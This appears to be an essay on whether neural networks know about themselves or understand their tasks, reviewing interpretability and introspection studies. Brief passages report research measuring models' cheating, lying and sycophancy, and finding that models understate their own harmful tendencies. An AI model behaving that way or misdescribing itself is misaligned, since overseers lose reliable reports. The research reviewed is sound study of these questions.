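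In another test, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. Memorised facts about its old behaviour can't easily explain this.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that two models may simply differ in their training data or in how they generalise. GPT-4o has to overcome its own tendencies to learn Llama's, which Llama already has. Testing in both directions shows that neither model did better just because it was more capable, but it doesn't remove this difficulty.

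Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its answer by computing it internally and then reading off the letter. A person can do something similar by imagining what she would say. This method would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. I would count it as a limited kind of access, since the model uses its own answer for a new purpose without writing it down. The access wouldn't extend to why the model would give that answer.

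The models in that study are old, but *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is a much broader test that includes recent ones. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often models did things such as giving in to pushback, cheating and lying under pressure, across many different conditions. They then asked each model to predict these rates. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 would mean the predictions followed the differences between conditions perfectly.

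| Answers used as the prediction | Given only a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The same model's answers about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. More importantly, asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. On some of the tests, most of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, so there was something for a model to know about itself. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better at picking out their own tendencies than smaller models. Asking about "you" had one consistent effect: models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower than their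 estimates for a generic agent.

A model can answer from a general theory of how AI assistants behave, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's account can answer from a general theory of why people choose stockings.

The two studies needn't conflict. Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and mostly asked about the next few characters, which a model might compute in a single pass. A model can't compute in a single pass how often it will give in across hundreds of conversations. They also found no advantage for self-prediction on a similar question, whether a model would change its answer when challenged. Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 76.5% of the time. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies, but this ability doesn't carry over easily from one task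 to another.

### Describing a tendency that nobody mentioned

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested for self-knowledge by training models to behave in a certain way, without describing that behaviour to them, and then asking the models about it. For instance, a model trained to prefer risky gambles might call itself risk-seeking, although its training examples contained only choices.

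In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on open models, training only a very small addition to a single layer. The models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about whether they wrote insecure code. When trained on a game where the model had to get another player to say a secret word, they were correct in 66% of answers for one word and 56% for another.

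The human texts that a model read in pretraining can't have described what it would learn later, so it isn't simply copying these answers. But Bozoukov and colleagues also found that adding one fixed vector to the activations could replace the training. One such vector, which they optimised to promote the trained behaviour, led a model to describe its code as insecure in 87% of answers. A vector that makes a model more likely to choose risky options may also make it more likely to say "risk" when someone asks "risk or safety?" In that case, the choice and the description have a common cause, and the model needn't have observed its own choices.

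One could test this explanation by asking the same model whether an unfamiliar person prefers risk or safety. If the answer is "risk" for everyone, we learn little from the model's answer about itself. Bozoukov and colleagues did show that the effect is specific to a topic. A vector from the risk experiment produced correct self-descriptions about insecure code in only about a fifth of answers.

Self-descriptions can be useful even if they have this simple origin. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on data that made them behave harmfully, then on data that reversed the change. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first training than before it or after the second. A model that tends to write harmful things might call itself harmful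 because of that same tendency, without observing itself. Someone monitoring the model could still use its ratings.

### Detecting an inserted concept

Experimenters can test a model's report about itself more directly if they control the internal state it is supposed to describe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector that represents bread. He then told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials he added the vector at a chosen strength, much as Bush and colleagues had done with their Sokoban network. The prompt text was the same on every trial, so a model that had only learned how people talk about their thoughts could not have told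 the trials apart.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials, before the concept had appeared in its own text. In 100 trials with no inserted concept, it never reported detecting one. Inserting concepts also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

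A success rate of 20% is low, and Lindsey emphasises that failure is normal. But it is still far above chance, since no false alarms in 100 trials means that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. The low success rate is a good reason not to rely on what a model reports about itself, but it doesn't show that those reports never depend on the model's internal state.

Lindsey also tested whether a model uses such information when it isn't asked directly about its thoughts. He inserted the word "bread" as though the model had written it in reply to an unrelated prompt. When asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. But if he had also inserted the vector for bread into the model's earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended and explain the choice. The model was evidently using information about its earlier activations, which led it to a false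 conclusion about who wrote the word.

### Is detection more than an alarm?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspect that models detect inserted concepts much as a smoke alarm detects smoke, without representing anything about themselves. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the *prompt* that it was obsessed with a concept. Lindsey's basic result had replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, but both models often classified these trials as insertions too. Even when the researchers offered "manipulated by the prompt" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

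Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect only that something is unusual. They want evidence that one representation is about another, since a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeded a threshold. This is a fair objection to calling the ability introspection in a strong sense, and Lindsey agrees that he has no direct evidence for such a representation. But the fact that something is unusual is still information about the model's state, and the model can report it.

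Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported detecting an insertion in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers. It named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had inserted.

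The models therefore seem to notice an anomaly and then guess what it is. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people can detect that something has happened in their minds and make up the details. In the controls, however, Qwen was just as likely at many layers to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, 29% of its answers claimed that it felt as though it had hands. Qwen still detected insertions more often than it made these errors at the better layers, but a "yes" by itself is weak evidence of detection.

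*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) investigates what produces the detection in Gemma 3 27B. It identifies features in the layers after the insertion that respond to many different disturbances and suppress later features that normally make the model answer "no". Other parts of the network, mostly in later layers, name the concept. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's inference from behaviour that noticing and naming are separate.

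Macar and colleagues also tested whether some insertions just push the model towards "yes" along a single direction. If that were the whole explanation, pushing in the opposite direction should make "yes" less likely. But for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an insertion both when the researchers added the difference between the two concepts and when they subtracted it. The mechanism is more complicated than a push towards agreement, though it could still be a complex alarm.

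The ability depends heavily on training. Before its later training, Gemma reported detecting a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers publish its intermediate training stages, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations responsible for refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

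Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar effect without changing the model. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights usually denied that a concept had been inserted, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the insertion. After the researchers added a document to its context arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine possible concepts the researchers had inserted, about a third of the 3.17 bits ($\log_2 9$) that perfect answers would carry. Lederman and Mahowald object that inserting a concept makes its name more likely anyway, so part of this result may not be recognition.

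*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the information in a network and the information available to it. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which one. At an early stage of pretraining, a probe could already find the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were correct 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of pretraining and some related stages, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

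They also found that the probe could find the disturbed sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network that had not begun training, which makes the model's success less impressive. Such a disturbance leaves an obvious trace, and a model can report that trace without a general ability to inspect its own computation. The model's success rate also dropped to 37.7% when the disturbance came six layers later. A model might be able to identify which sentence the researchers disturbed without being able to describe how it adds numbers.

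### Representations that a model can put into words

All of these experiments disturb the network artificially. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for accessible information in ordinary processing. They started from global workspace theory. According to this theory, most of the brain's processing happens in separate specialised systems, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of those systems can use.

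To find something similar in a language model, they estimated which words an activation would tend to make the model write, at that point or later. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the effect of small changes over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out words the model is ready to produce in many contexts, not just the word it is about to write.

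When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done" at the right moments, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply. In other cases, the list showed that the model had noticed a bug in code or a suspicious search result.

The method selects representations that the model could put into words, so the model's ability to report them is expected. The more important finding is that the model could also bring them up on instruction, use them in silent reasoning and apply them to different tasks. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. Most of the network's processing did not involve these representations.

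The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the original situations, where nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations mostly reversed the improvement. What the model was prepared to say thus influenced what it did, which is further evidence that the information was available for both report and action.

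This is better evidence of access awareness than a model's description of itself, because it doesn't depend on believing the description. But the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which tests the method more than the wider claims. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, questioned the researchers before publication. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions.

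### What access adds to the labels

Access matters most for the stricter accounts of **knowledge**. If knowing something requires being able to use it in reasoning and report, a language model can meet this requirement for the fact that 36 plus 59 is 95, but not for its own method of getting there, which is at most tacit knowledge. Sosa's reflective knowledge would also require the model to understand how it came by its answer, and its explanation of how it did the sum is false.

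The same case fits **intuition** fairly well. The model can make further use of the answer, but not of the steps behind it. A chess network's choice of move fits less well if intuition requires access to the judgement, because the network can only output its judgement. This wouldn't matter on Simon's definition, which requires only recognition.

Access does little to show whether a behaviour is an **instinct**. People know that they blink when something flies at their eyes, but blinking is still instinctive. If a model correctly reports that it tends to refuse certain requests, the report doesn't show how it acquired the tendency. Access to the *purpose* of a behaviour would count against calling it an instinct in James's sense only if the model used this information in choosing what to do.

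None of these results shows whether a language model has experiences. A model with access could be like Block's superblindsight patient, who has the information without the experience. Some workspace theorists reject this separation and think information becomes conscious by entering the workspace. On their view, both the findings of Gurnee and colleagues and the model's differences from the brain matter more. The model has no obviously separate input systems, and information spreads through it in a single pass, without the loops that the theory describes in people. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

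Asking the model doesn't help either. In one trial, Lindsey inserted the concept "constellations" into Opus 4.1. The model correctly detected it, and its answer also described a sudden awareness, with Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly. Lindsey could check the concept against the one he had inserted, but he couldn't check whether anything appeared vividly. A model trained on human descriptions of experience might well write the same sentence if nothing did.

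## Does a network understand what it does?

Understanding something means grasping how its parts depend on one another. Suppose Anna has memorised that 7 × 12 is 84, while Ben also sees that 7 × 13 must be 7 more. Both know the first product, but only Ben can work out a product he hasn't met before, or say how changing one of the numbers would change the answer. Someone who has forgotten what 7 × 12 is may still understand multiplication.

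As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, philosophers broadly agree that understanding involves seeing connections. Many also think that it lets people handle new situations and predict what would happen if things were different. A network that understands what it does should therefore get new cases right, and its answers should change correctly when something they depend on changes.

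### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for doing something well without grasping why it works. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that looks very like one. Gaudí had a plan and reasons for it, whereas each termite responds to what is immediately around it and has no idea of the finished mound. There are good reasons for the mound's shape, but the termites don't need to know them to build it.

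Training a network resembles the process that produced the termites, because it adjusts the weights to lower a loss without anyone having to grasp the reasons. But natural selection, which comprehends nothing, also produced Gaudí's brain. Dennett thought comprehension consists of many competences and comes in degrees. So a mindless training process may or may not produce comprehension, and we have to examine the network to find out.

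*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey from that year that asked 480 specialists in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power. Of those surveyed, 51% said it could and 49% said it could not. Supporters pointed to models' good results on tests of reading and reasoning. Opponents replied that predicting words teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning. A model can use the word "tickle" correctly, for example, without ever having felt a tickle.

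Mitchell and Krakauer also explain why good test results didn't settle the debate. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. But words such as "not" often gave the answer away, and when researchers removed this clue, BERT did little better than guessing.

Mitchell and Krakauer divide the debate into several questions, which they leave open. One is whether it makes sense to say that a language model understands. If it does, another is whether such models form concepts like ours, which include knowledge of what causes what. If they don't, an enormous store of statistical correlations might still serve the same purpose, perhaps as a new, non-human form of understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that their survey doesn't define understanding, and proposes testing for it with questions, answers and explanations.

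Asking a language model to explain how it got an answer is an unreliable test of whether it understands what it does. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the method taught in school for a sum it had done another way. It is easier to start with a network small enough for researchers to work out how it gets its answers.

### Adding on a circle

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 past a full turn, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network to do this addition on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input showed that 61 comes after 60.

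The network learned to treat numbers as rotations. For a whole number $k$, let

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The network represents $a$ by the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, which give the position of a pointer that has turned through the angle $w_k$ a total of $a$ times. It does the same for $b$, and then combines the two angles, $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, using a rule from school trigonometry:

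$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

A similar rule gives the sine. The network never has to subtract 113, because turning the pointer 113 times takes it through exactly $k$ full circles, an angle of $2\pi k$. The pointer therefore ends up in the same place after 130 turns as after 17.

To choose an answer, the network gives every number $c$ from 0 to 112 a score based on

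$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and less than 1 for every other number. But with a single value of $k$, some wrong answers score very close to 1, so the network adds up the scores for five values of $k$. The table compares the scores of the right answer to 60 + 70 and a wrong one, calculated from the formula with equal weight for each $k$.

| $k$ | Score for 17 (right) | Score for 25 (wrong) |
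|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

At $k = 14$ the two answers are almost tied, but the other rotations separate them clearly. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on this method by intervening on its output. Removing the five values of $k$ reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered its loss by 70%.

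The network didn't start out this way. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Then, after about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

The network changed gradually, even though the jump looks like a sudden insight. Nanda and colleagues tracked the change by measuring how well the network did at each stage with only the five rotations, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 rounds, the network memorised answers. From then until about round 9,400, removing the rotations damaged its answers to the training pairs more and more, so it was increasingly computing answers that it had memorised. Its answers to new pairs stayed poor during this time, and improved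 only between rounds 9,400 and 14,000, as the remains of the memorised answers disappeared.

Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, seems to have driven the change. It favours solutions that work with small weights, and the rotations need smaller weights than thousands of separately memorised answers do. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never changed in this way.

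This network gets almost 9,000 new cases right, and if $a$ goes up by one, its answer changes as it should. It therefore has some grasp of how the sum depends on both numbers. It grasps nothing more, since nobody can even give it a subtraction problem or a sum modulo 114. We can say that it understands addition modulo 113 only if we allow understanding to be this narrow.

Other networks don't always learn the same solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for this task. Still, rotations appear in more than one network design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric rules in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

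*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime number turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^{2+3} = 3^5$, which comes to 5. Researchers had earlier found no simple pattern of rotations in these networks and concluded that the networks used a less intelligible method, but arranging the numbers by these exponents makes the rotations easy to see. Failure to find a general method in a network is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

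### Rules that work only in places

Even so, language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic in a much less orderly way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single pass. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. The researchers could match 91% of these units to simple rules of thumb. One unit, for example, responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more probable. Others respond to features such as an even first number. The model's answer is the number with the most combined support from these rules.

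When the researchers disabled the units for one rule, accuracy on the problems to which it applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Disabling several of the rules relevant to a problem reduced accuracy much more, which suggests that each rule supplies part of the answer. The researchers also examined another model, Pythia, at different stages of its training. Its rules built up gradually, with no sign of the switch from one method to another that Nanda and colleagues saw.

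Using such a collection of rules differs from memorising answers. Suppose one rule narrows the answer to between 150 and 180, and another favours numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a third rule could pick out 158. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a similar method for 36 + 59, combining an estimate with a last digit. With enough reliable rules, a model would get every problem in a certain range right.

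The rules are less reliable for some problems than for others. When Llama gave a wrong answer, plenty of rules applied to the problem, but together they supported the right number too weakly. Such failures follow no principle of arithmetic, so a model may solve one subtraction and fail at another that seems equally easy. A child who forgets to carry, by contrast, gets a recognisable class of sums wrong.

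The four models also receive a number such as 226 as one symbol, which makes it hard to work digit by digit, as children learn to do at school. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models which receive each digit separately may have learned something else. The result applies only to immediate answers, since a model that writes out the steps can use the ordinary school method.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied a purer case of prediction without understanding in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error at all. The simulation followed Newton's laws, according to which the force between a planet and its sun is

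$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant.

To find out whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further to predict the forces, a task that a physicist who already knew Newton's mechanics could learn from very few examples. The network's predictions were poor. When a program that searches for formulas was applied to its predictions for five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all wrong. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time when the researchers used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

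The comparison is a little unfair, because a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network may have had no way of working out that mass from positions. A program that searches for formulas will also produce one for almost anything, so the strange laws may only describe the network's errors. But distance is missing from three of the five laws, even though the network could work it out from the positions it received.

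The network didn't need forces for its original task. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he knew that their orbits are ellipses, decades before Newton explained why. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so regularities like Kepler's were enough to predict their paths. The network could predict paths in any number of new solar systems and still fail at a closely related task. Testing a network only on new cases of the task it was trained for can make its understanding look much broader than it is.

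*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable gap between defining a concept and using it. Seven language models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time on each of two tasks, producing an example that met certain requirements and editing an example. When it had to say whether something was an example of the concept, it was wrong in more than a quarter of cases, where guessing would be wrong in half.

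In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the words rhymed, it answered correctly that they didn't.

Superhuman Go programs fail more dramatically. The opponent that Wang and colleagues trained to exploit KataGo's mistake about rings of stones could also beat other superhuman programs it hadn't trained against. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, whatever its shape. A person who has learned this from small clumps of stones can apply it to a ring, though she may have to count carefully. KataGo's assessment of whether a group is safe evidently depends on the group's shape, even though the capture rule doesn't. Its search program applies the rules of Go correctly, but the network often fails to detect the danger until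 it is too late to escape.

None of these failures comes from a 2026 system, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the latest models make such mistakes. The language models in the arithmetic and concept tests appeared between 2021 and early 2025, and the Go results date from 2022 to 2024. The orbit network was built for a single experiment, so testing a newer chatbot would answer a different question. Newer models may well do better on the concept test, but a fair repeat would need new questions, because Mancoridis and colleagues published theirs and later models may have trained on them.

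### What does a failure show?

A system's failure at a task shows that it lacks understanding only if understanding guarantees success. But people can fail at tasks they understand. Someone who wrongly says that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents still understands addition, and Kahneman and Klein found that professionals can be skilled at one task and poor at another that looks much the same.

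Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, each of which produces a pattern of errors. If a student thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, all her haiku will be wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen exam questions can therefore show whether a person understands the concept. But a model's errors needn't follow these patterns, so it could pass the same exam without understanding. GPT-4o's explanation, mistake and correction don't fit any single misconception about rhyme.

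This is a good reason not to treat exam results as proof that a model understands, but it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't. A person writing a poem in a hurry can also write a word that doesn't rhyme and notice on reading it back. Producing a rhyme may require planning the end of a line in advance, which isn't needed to recognise one in finished lines, and many of the smaller models in the couplet experiments didn't plan this way. GPT-4o's mistake may therefore have been a failure of planning. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such errors, but they support this with examples of the errors, not with a comparison group of people.

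The number of failures matters too. Suppose a system that understands a concept still slips on 5% of questions, independently each time (an invented figure). On a ten-question test, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake, so a single mistake is little evidence that it doesn't understand. Its chance of making at least four is only about 0.1%, so occasional slips can't explain a failure rate of 40%, although difficult questions might.

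To test whether models were at least consistent, Mancoridis and colleagues had each one produce an example of a concept and then judge its own example in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini in less than 2%. GPT-4o's inconsistency suggests that it lacked a firm grasp of the concepts. But consistency doesn't guarantee understanding, since a model can be consistently wrong.

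KataGo shows a different pattern of failure. It beats the best human players in ordinary play but loses almost every time to one strategy, so its failures are consistent but confined to one part of the game. This suggests that it has learned a great deal about how stones depend on one another but has missed something about rings. Denying it all understanding of Go for this reason would be like denying that a doctor understands medicine because she regularly misses one rare disease. Still, the gap is large for so strong a player, and nothing in its ordinary games would have revealed it.

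### Kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz propose asking which mechanism a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than whether language models in general understand. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before.

| Kind | What the network connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge in the same way in several languages and in pictures |
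| State-of-the-world | Things and their properties, as they are now | A network keeps track of the pieces on a game board |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule that they have in common | Nanda and colleagues' network adds by rotation |

Conceptual understanding of the Golden Gate Bridge requires more than an activation that goes up whenever the bridge is mentioned. The activation should respond more strongly to that bridge than to other famous landmarks, and it should influence what the model does. Researchers at Anthropic tested this influence by setting the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. When someone then asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

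The main example of the next kind is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the board or the rules. This is hard because a single move can turn over several of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show who owns each square. Researchers could still read the whole board from the network's activations, most easily when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When they changed the activations so that a disc appeared to belong to the other player, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is close to a direct test of whether the network's answers change correctly when the situation changes.

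Beckmann and Queloz's proposal allows for simpler mechanisms to remain alongside more sophisticated ones, so a model can have a general method for one problem and a patchwork of rules for the next. Othello-GPT, for example, seemed to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then.

Vafa and colleagues provide evidence that even a good representation of the board may be of limited use. They gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a small number of labelled games, and tested how they labelled others. A network that relied on the board to learn new tasks should not tend to confuse different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.62 at telling different boards apart, while one that started from random weights scored 0.84. The networks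 that had already learned Othello tended to treat two boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

The two results are compatible. The interventions show that Othello-GPT's representation of the board influences its moves, but they don't show that a network will use the board for a task unrelated to legal moves. Similarly, a commuter may know every turn on her way to work but be unable to point towards her house from the office. On this evidence, a network can have state-of-the-world understanding but use it only for the task it learned it from.

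The distinction also affects whether "intuition" is the right word. Sun defines intuition as understanding without explicit reasons, which fits the addition network fairly well because it uses a general method that it can't state. Llama's immediate answers to subtraction problems fit Simon's idea of recognition better, since each rule responds to a familiar feature of the problem.

### The objection that no computer understands

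Some critics would reject all three kinds of understanding for machines. Before Beckmann and Queloz made their proposal, Bishop (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* that AI systems make strange mistakes because computation can't produce understanding, so teaching them about causes wouldn't help. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the symbols. The answers may be excellent, but the person doesn't understand them. On this view, a network that adds by rotation and not from memory has a better rule book but still doesn't understand addition.

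Bishop also makes the testable claim that a trained network has no internal representation of the relationships between its training examples. This is false of the addition network, which places all 113 numbers on circles, where their positions determine how any two combine. It had to learn this arrangement from the training pairs because it received the numbers as unrelated symbols.

This correction doesn't affect the Chinese room argument, which doesn't depend on what the rules are. For the same reason, the failures don't support the argument. If even a flawless Go program would understand nothing, KataGo's defeats are not evidence that it lacks understanding. Beckmann and Queloz could give up much of what Bishop objects to, since they often describe what they find as a functional analogue of human understanding. But they would still need their distinctions under some other name, because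 a network that has memorised its sums and one that computes them will give different answers to a new pair of numbers.

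## What depends on the choice of word?

A hospital manager who hears that a network knows what pneumonia looks like will expect it to recognise pneumonia at other hospitals too. If she hears that it has an intuition for pneumonia, she might ask which patients it learned from. The choice between the three words matters in practice mainly because each suggests a different way the network could fail.

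Knowledge should carry over to new uses. A doctor who knows what pneumonia looks like can recognise it on an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine, and can also point to the affected part of the lung. Kahneman and Klein's conditions imply that an intuition should hold wherever the environment resembles the one it was learned in. An instinct should respond to its trigger even where the response achieves nothing, as when a goose keeps making the rolling motion after someone has taken the egg away. These are rules of thumb, since people sometimes fail to apply what they know and some digger wasps break their routine, but we can still test a network against them.

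### A classifier changes hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new images from the same two sources and on images from Indiana.

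The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the hospitals it had trained on, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a program could do well without looking at the lungs at all. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the two hospitals' images with pneumonia and 20% of those without. A program that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and broke ties at random, would therefore have an AUC of about

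$$\frac{1 + 0.92 - 0.20}{2} = 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues tried this on their test images and got 0.861. A network could easily learn to do the same. They trained a separate network to tell the hospitals apart, and it recognised more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

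To test whether networks use such clues, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how unevenly the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
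| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Every uneven split raised the score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern is what one would expect if the networks had relied on signs of the hospital instead of signs of the disease.

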